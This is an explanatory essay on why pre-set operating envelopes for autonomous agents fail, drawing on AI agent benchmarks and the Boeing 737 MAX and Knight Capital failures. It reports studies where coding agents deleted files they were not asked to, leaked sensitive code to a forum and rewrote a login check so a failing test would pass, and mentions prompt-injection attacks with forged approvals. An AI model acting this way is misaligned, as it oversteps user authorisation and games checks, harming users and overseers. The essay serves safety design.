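# Why pre-specified operating envelopes for autonomous agents fail, and how to design better ones

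## What an operating envelope is, and why continuous action strains it

An operating envelope is a set of limits, fixed in advance, within which an autonomous system may act without further approval. For example, a driverless taxi company specifies the streets and weather in which its cars may drive. A programmer lists the folders that a software agent may change. The agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by issuing commands. The word "envelope" comes from aviation, where a flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely.

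Writers on AI agents use several names for the idea. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an agent, calls it an "Agent Operating Envelope". The envelope lists permitted and prohibited actions, required approvals, bounds on resources, and the conditions for revoking the agent's mandate and for escalation (passing a decision to a person or another reviewer). *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) prefers "delegation envelope". Under its rule, the system acts inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. The same paper also gives the main reason for writing limits in advance. Institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual decisions, and an agent that needed a signature for every step would save little work.

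### The four parts

Besides written limits, a working envelope needs a monitor, a means of enforcement and a fallback. The monitor measures whether the agent is inside the limits, and enforcement blocks or alters an action that would cross them. The fallback is what the system does when it reaches a limit, such as stopping, handing over to a person or switching to a simpler controller. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) makes a similar division between monitors that compare planned and observed behaviour, supervisors that enforce budgets and escalation rules, and fallbacks for when assumptions fail.

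In automated driving, the written limits are the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the makers designed the system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles, contained all four parts as adopted. The manufacturer sets the ODD. The driving system must recognise conditions such as rain, fog, time of day, lane markings and road category, check them before it activates, and detect when one of them no longer holds. At the boundary it must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place, and it may leave only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules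 for such systems in June 2026. The draft of those rules also required manufacturers to describe the ODD, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under guidance from the University of York, a manufacturer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe within the stated conditions may need to narrow them.

For a software agent, the limits are mostly permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers around Codex, the company's coding agent. A sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment, restricts the files, networks and programs Codex can reach, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. On a user's own machine, the operating system by default blocks Codex from using the network and from changing files outside the current workspace. Monitoring and enforcement almost coincide here, because the operating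 system checks an attempted write and refuses it in one step. If Codex asks to go beyond its limits, the user reviews the request or can have a second AI agent review it. If that agent breaks down or takes too long, the action does not run.

The cost budget in reinforcement learning is a more abstract case. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and the rule for choosing actions that comes out of training is called a policy. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a second number, cost, and a budget for it. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

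$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where π is the policy, J_r its expected total reward, J_c its expected total cost (later steps count for less in both) and *d* the budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why cost gets its own account. If designers simply subtract 100 points of reward for a collision, a system may still choose the collision when it expects to earn more elsewhere.

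In a CMDP, the budget *d* is the written limit and the cost signal is the monitor. Training enforces the limit by steering the system towards policies that keep to the budget. The basic model has no fallback, and the budget applies only to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process with a maximum temperature, where the constraint keeps the expected cost of overheating low over many runs but does not prohibit overheating in any one of them. With an average budget of 1, a policy complies if ninety-nine runs have a cost of zero and the hundredth has a cost of 100. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that handle separate requests, since a limit on expected cost does not directly express whether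 each request stayed within its own budget. Fan and colleagues prove that whenever the budget rules out every policy that would otherwise earn the highest reward, the best remaining policy uses the whole budget.

### An invented refund agent

The mechanisms are easier to see in a made-up example, because real deployments differ in too many ways at once. An online shop runs an agent that answers customer complaints. It handles 2,000 tickets a day and takes one action on each. It may refund up to $100 a ticket without approval. The shop judges it by the share of tickets that it resolves and that customers do not reopen within seven days. This is a reasonable measure, similar to the one Cuneo and colleagues use for their fictional banking assistant, which does not count repeat calls to correct an error as success. Unlike the shop's agent, though, the banking assistant needs the client's approval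 for every payment.

The shop wants to refund people who have a fair claim. No payment system can check whether a claim is fair, so the shop specifies a dollar amount instead. The intended safe region is the set of cases the designers would accept if they could judge each one, and the written envelope only approximates it.

The monitor adds another region, the set of cases it reports as inside the limits. For a refund, this region hardly differs from the written envelope, because the amount is a number in a database. On a foggy road, the two can differ more. If the ODD requires 200 metres of visibility and the sensors read 250 when the true figure is 150, the car drives on in conditions that the written limits exclude. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) build this gap into their definitions in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They define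 the ODD of a language-model agent as a certified subset of possible states of the world, but the check uses an estimate of the state computed from sensor data, so a wrong estimate can produce a wrong result even when the check itself works correctly.

Mismatches between these regions produce two kinds of error. The envelope may permit unsafe conduct. For example, an agent with a $100 refund limit can refund $80 to a thief who has taken over a customer's account. The envelope may also forbid safe conduct. The same agent can't refund a customer whose $140 kettle arrived in pieces, so the customer has to wait for a member of staff.

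Better drafting reduces both kinds of error, but some of each will probably remain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) write in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that ODDs "necessarily remain approximations" of real conditions. The range of a single parameter is often easy to state, but it is harder to specify how parameters affect one another. For example, a safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Similarly, suppose a car is safe at 100 km/h on a dry road and at 50 km/h in heavy rain. An ODD that lists "up to 100 km/h" and "up to heavy rain" as separate ranges also allows 100 km/h in heavy rain, which its writers did not intend.

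Christensen and colleagues propose drawing the boundary from recorded data. Every recorded condition known to lie outside the domain must fall outside the boundary, but designers can exclude some valid conditions. They set a "false-exclusion budget", the share of valid conditions they are willing to leave out. This asymmetry is sensible for an aircraft, but it protects only against bad conditions that someone has recorded.

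Tightening a limit usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the shop lowers the refund limit to $20, a thief gets less, but many more honest customers wait. Monitors involve a similar trade-off, and *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends setting their thresholds by explicitly weighing missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of human reviewers. Needless refusals do harm because they use up staff time and give users a reason to remove the limits altogether. Codex allows users to do this with a single setting that switches off both the sandbox and the approval requests.

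### What limits restrict

Most limits restrict one of four things: a single action, a state, a running total or an outside condition.

The refund agent's $100 limit applies to single actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) includes lists of permitted and prohibited actions and caps on individual transactions among the controls on an agent's tools, and these also apply to single actions. A limit on states applies to the condition of the system or of whatever it acts on. For example, a reactor must stay below its maximum temperature, or an account balance must not go below zero. Such a limit can catch harm that nobody foresaw when listing the prohibited actions, if someone can measure the state.

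Limits on running totals require a record of what the agent has already done. The financial-services paper includes "velocity caps", which restrict how much an agent may do in a given time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that administer computer clusters, gives each agent and each session a budget for tool calls, changes per time window and spending. Bensalem and colleagues add a limit on how far an agent may proceed before a checkpoint. The agent cannot change outside conditions, such as rain or the time of day, so when they go out of bounds it can only notice and fall back.

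An envelope can easily set exact limits on each step but none on the total. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) formally defines a run as compliant if, at every step, the action is on the permitted list, the subject matter is within scope, certain facts hold about the state, and the regulatory rules hold for the state and the action together. This test covers a total only if the designers store that total as part of the state. If the refund agent's only limit is $100 a ticket, it can pay out $200,000 a day without breaking that limit. Cuneo and colleagues therefore ask whoever authorises a deployment to consider the sequence of actions and the aggregate exposure as well as the individual permissions.

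### Exposure

A small error in an envelope matters little if the system acts once, but a system that acts all day runs into the same error repeatedly. Its chance of doing harm therefore depends on the number of actions as much as on the quality of the limits.

Suppose that one permitted action in 100,000 does serious harm. The agent might, for instance, send a customer's new address to a violent former partner who still has access to an old shared account. Suppose also that errors are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely. In 30 days the agent takes 60,000 actions, and the chance of at least one serious harm is

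$$1-(1-0.00001)^{60{,}000} \approx 0.45$$

or about 45 percent. For a single day the figure is 2 percent, and over a year it is above 99.9 percent. If the shop wanted to keep the 30-day chance down to 1 percent, it would need a harm rate of about one in six million.

Few shops could establish such a rate by watching the agent, because a first month without serious harm is weak evidence that the limits are right. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the chance of such a month is 55 percent. If the rate is one in 20,000, five times worse, the chance is still about 5 percent.

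The rate also depends on the inputs the agent receives. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 percent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86 percent if those numbers are reversed, and 90.7 percent with the proportions of cats and dogs found in Germany. The refund agent's "one in 100,000" likewise depends on the mix of tickets, so a rate measured in March may be wrong for December.

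The most doubtful assumption in the calculation is that errors are independent. One model reads all the tickets, so if it misreads one, it will probably misread similar ones. Suppose that harmful errors come in batches of 50, at the same average rate. The expected number of harms in 30 days is still 0.6, but the chance of any harm falls from 45 percent to about 1.2 percent. The shop would then see a bad batch about once every seven years, with 50 serious harms at once.

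Correlation therefore makes a clean record even less informative, and it changes which limits are worth having. A cap on each refund limits the loss from each error, whether errors are scattered or bunched. A cap on the hourly total, or a monitor that halts the agent after several similar complaints, can stop a batch of errors early, though neither does much about isolated errors. Errors can also be correlated across agents, so ten shops that use the same model do not have ten independent risks. Cuneo and colleagues note that correlated failures may call for assessing several deployments together.

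In these figures, only the number of actions changes, while the shop's limits, its customers, the agent's habits and the meaning of the seven-day score stay as they were on the first day. Over months of continuous use, some of these will change too, and the five failures below differ mainly in which of them change.

| Failure | What stays fixed | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gap: the rules allow conduct that the designers would reject | The written limits and the intended safe region | Only the agent, which comes upon a gap that existed from the start |
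| Accumulation: permitted steps add up to harm | The limit on each step | The total |
| Distribution shift: the agent runs in conditions its designers did not test | The written limits | The conditions |
| Boundary-hugging: optimisation uses up the safety margin | The limit and the point where harm begins | The agent's usual behaviour, towards the limit |
| Outcome drift: a monitored number changes its meaning | The measurement and its target | The link between the number and the thing it stands for |

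## Specification gaps: unwanted actions that the rules allow

A specification gap is a difference between the envelope as first written and the safe region its designers intended. It can forbid safe conduct or permit unsafe conduct, the two errors described earlier. A customer who is wrongly refused, like the owner of the broken $140 kettle, will at least complain. Unwanted conduct that the envelope permits is harder to notice, because the monitor checks the agent's behaviour only against the written limits.

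Engineers of automated vehicles call this a "semantic gap", which *Safe AI* (2022) defines as a discrepancy between intended and specified functionality. In software engineering, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) uses the term "requirement gap" and considers one closed only when the requirements permit exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would judge acceptable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term "specification gap" to AI agents. Economists traditionally worry that an employee or manager will pursue private interests at the expense of the principal, the person who delegated the work. According to the paper, an AI agent has no interests of its own, but its decisions can still diverge from the principal's wishes, partly because no principal can write down an objective completely.

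### Four kinds of gap

The simplest kind is an omission. Suppose the refund agent can also issue store credit. The shop capped refunds at $100 but didn't think to cap store credit, so the agent gives the kettle's owner $400 in credit. She doesn't reopen the ticket, the agent's score improves, and the log contains no violation.

An ambiguous rule does cover the case, but it has more than one reasonable reading. If the shop allows refunds "within 30 days", the agent may count from the order or from the delivery. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a test in which a user asked an agent to send the performance dates from some show records to a booking agent. The agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought the extra details went beyond the instruction, but the AI model that scored the test treated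 them as context. Regulatory requirements can be ambiguous too. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) warns that a system may conform to one interpretation of an imprecise requirement, only for the regulator to settle on another.

Designers often care about something they cannot measure, so they write a rule about a measurable stand-in. The shop might require a photograph of the damage before any refund. A customer can send a picture of somebody else's broken kettle, and the agent that pays has followed the rule. Coding agents find such shortcuts themselves. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, told an agent that a test was failing with the message "unauthorized" and asked it to make the test pass. The agent rewrote the login check to let everyone through. The test passed, but it was only a stand-in for a working and secure page.

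The same thing happens with people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes an example from economics in which a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair. The garage can easily count repairs but not honest diagnoses, so the mechanics have a reason to mislead customers about what needs fixing.

The remaining kind of gap arises when a limit is written in terms that the monitor cannot observe. The shop could write "refund only if the customer did not cause the damage". That wording matches what the shop intends, but nothing in its records shows who dropped the kettle, so the limit that operates in practice is whatever the monitor can check. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) notes that the gap between what sensors register and what it means about the world is much wider for autonomous systems than for ordinary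 control systems. A thermostat measures the temperature it controls, whereas a self-driving car has to infer from pixels that the shape ahead is a child.

When a monitor can't measure what a limit is meant to achieve, the designer can either set the limit on a stand-in that the monitor can measure or write the intended outcome as a limit that the monitor can't check.

### Why no list of limits is complete

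A complete contingent contract, as economists call it, is an enforceable agreement that specifies what follows from every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall well short of this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties would not want it to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

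They apply this to reward functions in reinforcement learning and conclude that errors in them are routine and largely unavoidable. An envelope is cruder than a reward function, since it only sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, but its drafters meet the same obstacles. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether an action is acceptable depends on the circumstances.
2. In an open environment, designers cannot foresee all the circumstances that matter.
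3. Among those they do foresee, some cost too much to work out and write down, and others resist any description that a monitor could check.
4. Designers cannot replace the list with a general rule that captures their own judgement, because much of that judgement is tacit.
5. So they cannot establish that an envelope which lets an agent do useful work in an open environment permits only acceptable actions.

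Whether a rule is good can depend on facts that the rule doesn't mention. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that carries boxes across a room and finds a vase in its path. "Don't break the vase" seems a safe rule unless the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients need urgently. It becomes a good rule again if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery.

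Designers miss circumstances partly because some are too obvious to mention. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. An automated analysis may report that no robot could comply, because the walls might move and hit it. No person would think to specify that walls stay still. Designers also miss circumstances that do not exist yet. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that operate people's online accounts, observes that a contract can hardly settle in advance how an agent may act, because platforms redesign their interfaces, agents become more capable and regulators change their expectations.

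Even a known omission can be hard to fix. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* cites an infusion pump whose incomplete specification produced a false alarm during verification, and engineers had to make the specification much more complex to remove it. A limit that the monitor cannot verify is also as hard to enforce as a contract term that a court cannot observe or verify, which economists call non-contractible.

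The fourth premise matters most for language models because it concerns whether designers could solve the problem by describing how they judge cases and having a machine apply the description. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* argues that the machine would have to reproduce how people use tacit knowledge, handle unfamiliar cases and revise their views as evidence changes. It would amount to a "human simulator" for the task, which nobody yet knows how to build. *Autonomics* (2019) argues that it is often "close to impossible" to state what an autonomous system should do even in one given situation.

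The conclusion is only that nobody can certify that an envelope has no dangerous gaps. It does not prove that every envelope has one, and it gives no estimate of how large the gaps are. It also depends on the environment being open. *Safe AI* defines an "open context" as one that nobody can specify fully enough to define the desired behaviour for each set of conditions. The conclusion follows almost trivially from that definition, and the real dispute is over whether a particular deployment is open. A chess program's environment is not open. The refund agent's is partly open, because its payment commands form a short, fixed list but its customers can write anything.

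### Listing what is allowed instead

One objection is that designers should list the permitted actions and block the rest, because a list of prohibitions permits anything it omits. Security engineers call this approach default deny. The shop would list order lookups, replies and refunds up to $100. Store credit is not on the list, so the agent could not issue it, even though nobody at the shop had considered the danger.

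Default deny is an improvement because when the designers forget a type of action, the result is a delay instead of a loss. It also escapes part of the argument above, since an envelope that permits nothing has no permissive gaps. But the agent needs permission to act in order to be useful, and granting it brings the difficulty back.

A list of permitted actions has to include everything the agent will legitimately need. Somebody can work this out for a conventional program with one function. It is harder for a general-purpose agent because, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains, a language model can carry out so many functions that it "represents all possible programs at once". The paper adds that existing research on enforcing such policies does not solve the problem of writing them. If 3 percent of the shop's tickets need an unlisted action, such as sending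 a spare lid or correcting an invoice, 60 customers a day must wait for a member of staff. The shop will then feel pressure to lengthen the list, and each addition could allow another unwanted action.

The more serious gaps are inside the permitted actions. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a command that sends a given amount of money to a given recipient. Once the command is on the list, the agent can still fill in any recipient. *MetaPermit* (2026) discusses a banking test in which the user's legitimate task, a refund, requires this kind of command. An attacker tries to make the agent use it to send 0.01 to another account, with private information in the subject line. A default-deny list permits the command, and no sensible cap would stop a payment that small, even though its subject line would disclose private information.

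Designers can respond by restricting what each command may contain. In ToolFence, a separate model is given only the user's request and the tool definitions, and it determines which parameters carry authority and what values the task allows. MetaPermit uses a model to check whether the command and its inputs fit the task. Both approaches narrow the gap considerably. But when the refund agent sends $80 to a thief who has taken over an account, the command, recipient and amount can all match those of an honest refund, because the facts that distinguish the two lie outside the command.

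Default deny therefore closes every permissive gap only if each permitted action is acceptable in every situation that meets its written conditions. This again requires a complete contract, though for fewer actions. A shorter list still helps, especially when its entries are narrow. A broad entry such as "run a shell command" permits nearly everything the designers meant to exclude.

### Do agents fill the gaps themselves?

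People work under incomplete contracts all the time, and most of them avoid causing damage that their contracts don't mention. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain this by implied terms. A person whose contract mentions only moving boxes will still walk around a vase in her path, because she knows that courts, customers and her own conscience would count breaking it against her. The robot in their example has no access to these outside norms and ignores the vase. They conjecture that a robust solution will need machines that can consult such norms.

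Researchers can now test the conjecture with language models. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, argues that models can reconstruct much of what the parties to a human contract left out, and calls them "superb receivers". But a model that recognises an implied term may not act on it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated and carried out contracts with one another. They failed to include useful contingencies and broke their contracts when it was convenient.

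Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on delegated tasks with AuthorizationBench, a benchmark published in October 2026. It measures whether agents stay within their authorisation, meaning what the person in charge has allowed rather than what the software makes possible. Each task has an "authorisation contract" that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and one or more specific actions that exceed the authorisation. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but posting there from the user's account exceeds the authorisation. In the run the paper illustrates, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix.

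The researchers started from 44 documented cases in which an agent overstepped, drawn from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task, then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure to produce 242 more, for 286 in total. They deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible in the test environment, but every task can be completed without it. A simulated user answers questions but never volunteers a warning.

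Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 percent of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5 percent, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6 percent, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Across configurations, the share of tasks completed was not correlated with the share of runs in which agents exceeded their authorisation.

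More reasoning did not help overall, as the rate was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0 to 13.9 percent, but Claude Sonnet 5 worsened from 16.2 to 19.6 percent.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under benign pressure (23.5 percent of runs) than under malicious injection (17.6 percent). Benign pressure might be a vague instruction, an urgent item next to the assigned one, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Malicious injection means planted text that commands the forbidden action or forges an approval for it. One possible reason for the difference is that developers train models to distrust planted commands, whereas a convenient shortcut looks like part of the job. Defending an agent only against malicious injection would leave the more common problem in this test unaddressed.

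Zhang and colleagues report a 19.2 percent failure rate, but they built every task around a known way of overstepping and added a pressure to do it. Everyday work may well produce a lower rate, so they go too far in writing that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what was authorised. On the other hand, the scoring counts only the oversteps named in each contract, and no run could exceed 35 turns, so the benchmark misses whatever happens over days of continuous use.

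In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24.3 percent of the combinations of task and configuration, at least one of the three runs overstepped. If every run carried the same independent risk of 19.2 percent, the figure would be about 47 percent, so a given agent evidently tends to overstep on the same tasks again. A shop with 2,000 tickets a day could therefore see many oversteps if a common type of ticket is among those tasks, but testing also has a fair chance of finding them beforehand.

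Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs in which they consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6 percent of other runs. The difference remains after adjusting for model, harness, effort and subject area, but it does not establish that asking prevents oversteps. Some tasks may both invite questions and give agents less reason to overstep, and a model cautious enough to ask may be cautious in other ways. Not every question was a request for permission. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both an overstep and a question, the agent asked its first question only after it had overstepped.

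### What a written boundary adds

AuthorizationBench mostly tests unstated limits. In May 2026, Qu and colleagues published a study that measured what happens when someone states the limits explicitly. They gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, where a careless agent could do damage. One folder contained rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a service's passwords. Of the four agents they illustrate, three deleted the password file.

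For 76 of these scenarios, the researchers wrote two versions of the request, identical except that one stated what the agent was and was not authorised to do. They ran both versions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three different models.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overstepped with the scope statement | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
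| Sonnet-4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The researchers saw this as a warning about measurement, since a benchmark that states the boundary no longer tests whether an agent can infer it. The result is encouraging for anyone who writes envelopes, because plain text prevented most of the oversteps when it named the conduct at issue, even with nothing to enforce it.

The effect was much weaker outside this hand-picked set. In the study's main collection of 500 scenarios, where the wording, files and available traps also varied, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4 percent of scenarios with no stated boundary and in 11.8 percent with an explicit one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one run, an agent called OpenHands even deleted a folder that included a document marked "do not delete", on the grounds that it was clearing up temporary leftovers. Written limits seem to work best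 when they are specific and the agent has little else to weigh against them. They cannot rule out an action that the designers did not think of.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often agents overstep, using a method that searches for scenarios in which they do. The method assembles harmless-looking tasks from a library of parts, keeps a running estimate of how often each type of task leads agents to overstep, and runs more tests on the types with the highest rates. It also adds small nudges, such as a line about a demo in five minutes. Agents went out of scope in 19.51 percent of 10,000 runs across four coding agents and five models, with rates from 4.80 to 57.20 percent for different combinations of agent and model.

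SNARE's 19.51 and AuthorizationBench's 19.2 are close by coincidence. SNARE steers towards failure, so its figure shows how often the method can provoke an overstep. It also uses a broader scoring rule that counts any unrequested addition or deletion of a file. Some scenarios triggered on every combination tested, including some that explicitly forbade the action and some that explicitly allowed it. The scoring rule probably accounts for part of both results, so they don't prove that agents ignore written limits.

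The software's safety rankings also differ between the two studies. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the May study, between 0.2 and 4.5 percent depending on the model, and by far the highest in SNARE, with an average of 36.2 percent. The studies used different model versions, scenarios and scoring. Choosing an agent based on either ranking would be a considerable risk.

### Partial remedies

Stating the purpose of a limit along with the limit itself can narrow the gaps. The shop could add to its $100 cap that compensation, in whatever form, should match what the customer lost. The agent would then have a reason to reject $400 of credit for a $140 kettle, although no rule mentions credit. But the same sentence could persuade the agent to refund the full $140 despite the cap, so the shop should let the agent use the purpose only as a reason to refuse or ask, never to loosen a rule. *PolicyGuide*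 (2026), a system that checks an agent's steps against a company's policy, takes the opposite approach and instructs its checking model to apply exactly the conditions the policy states and infer no others. This avoids needless refusals, but still allows unwanted actions that the policy fails to mention.

Designers can also list the assets they want to protect and limit what may happen to them by any route. A shop that caps refunds at $100 restricts only one way of giving money away. It could instead rule that "no ticket may leave a customer more than $100 better off in cash, credit, vouchers or goods", which also covers store credit and methods that nobody has thought of. Designers could similarly give a coding agent a list of files and databases that it must not alter with any command. This works only for assets that somebody remembers to list and can measure, but a business usually has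 fewer valuable assets than ways of damaging them.

Default deny suits irreversible actions best, such as wiping a database or an inbox, because its benefits are largest there and its delays affect the fewest steps. PolicyGuide blocks every tool that changes a record until the system's own data confirm each stated condition. *ClawGuard* (2026) has a model draft a minimal set of permissions for each task, and holds actions such as file deletions for the user's approval when it is unclear whether the task needs them. Designers still have to decide what counts as irreversible. Deleting a file may be harmless if there is a backup, but a sent email containing a customer's address cannot be recalled.

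Finally, designers can search for gaps before deployment. SNARE is a good model for this work because it steers towards failure, though that also makes it a poor guide to everyday rates. The shop could have a second AI agent play thousands of customers who try to end a ticket more than $100 better off, and it would probably find the store credit gap before a real customer did. Finding no unwanted actions would be weak evidence of safety, as would a first month without serious harm. After 1,000 realistic test tickets with no unwanted action, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or six tickets a day, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

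*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that engineers usually close the gaps they find by adding a service or operating mode for each one. Every addition makes the vehicle more complicated and less flexible, and there are always more rare and novel situations to cover.

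## Permitted steps that add up to a harmful result

An envelope can fail even when each step it permits is acceptable on its own. Suppose a customer of the online shop buys a coffee machine for $480 and then opens five tickets about it. The refund agent pays $96 on each. No payment exceeds the $100 cap, but together they refund the full price, which would have needed staff approval as a single refund.

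This is accumulation, in which small permitted effects add up to a large one. If a limit caps each step's effect at *c*, the total after *N* steps can reach *Nc*, so the limit controls the total only if something else controls *N*. If the shop's number of tickets doubles, the maximum it could refund in a day rises from $200,000 to $400,000 with no change to the rule. Lowering the cap is a poor way to control the total. To limit refunds to $10,000 a day at the current 2,000 tickets, the shop would have to cap each refund at $5, which would make the agent useless for most complaints.

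A system can also enter a permitted state from which every course of action leads out of the envelope. Suppose the agent may promise replacement goods as long as each replacement leaves the warehouse by the promised day. The warehouse can pack 50 a day, and the agent can't withdraw a promise. On Wednesday morning, the agent has already promised 150 replacements by Friday, and it promises one more. No replacement will be late until Friday evening, so the monitor reports nothing. But the warehouse can pack only 150 in the three days left, so one replacement will be late whatever the agent does.

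Switching the agent off on Wednesday would stop a total from growing. It would do nothing for the 151st customer.

### The stabiliser limit on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, the engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

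Boeing limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in a single activation. The original limit was 0.6 degrees, out of a physical maximum of 4.2 degrees nose-down, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests at low speeds. This reduced the number of uncorrected activations needed to use up the whole range from seven to two.

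The limit applied to each activation separately. The American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that MCAS moved the stabiliser by a set increment, whatever the stabiliser's current position. Pilots could reverse the movement with electric switches on the control wheel, but doing so also reset the software. If the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds later, MCAS activated again.

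On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* reports more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in about the last six minutes of the flight. The crew countered them, but did not fully reverse the last few. Shortly after the captain handed control to the first officer, one of these movements lowered the trim reading from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Further movements lowered it again. By the end, the pull on the control column had reached 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft was still descending. All 189 people on board died.

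Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew apparently switched off the electric trim after it had moved automatically twice, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column. The NTSB reported that the trim later appeared to be on again. It then moved automatically once more, and the nose dropped.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development. KNKT reported that they judged it no worse than a single activation because they assumed pilots would fully reverse each movement before the next. Under that assumption, the movements would not add up. In 2016, an engineer asked about repeated activations after watching a pilot struggle in a simulator, according to a CBS News report on a later investigation. Boeing's hazard assessment did not simulate repeated activations.

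Accumulation was one of several causes. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was misaligned. The manuals did not mention MCAS, an alert for sensor disagreement did not work on that aircraft, and the two pilots coordinated poorly. Among the repairs the FAA listed, comparing the two sensors deals with the false trigger, and two other changes deal with accumulation. MCAS may activate only once in each high-angle event, until the angle has returned to a low value, and it must stop moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control through the column. This last limit also addresses loss of escape, since it depends on whether the pilots can recover from the stabiliser's position.

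### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs how this process went wrong on 1 August 2012.

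In the preceding days, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the router's eight servers. The setting that turned on the new function on seven servers therefore turned on an abandoned function on the eighth. The abandoned function had been designed to count completed trades and stop when the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function, which now kept trading after the order was filled.

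The eighth server received 212 parent orders and sent child orders for them continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. The average trade was about 100 shares, an unremarkable size. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million.

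Knight had limits, but none restrained its total exposure. One kept the price of an order within 9.5 percent of the market price. It did not cover these orders, which had arrived before the market opened, and it would not have stopped repeated orders at ordinary prices. The account where the positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the router. Staff could see the positions on a monitoring screen, but it showed no limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no firm-wide exposure limit that could block new orders.

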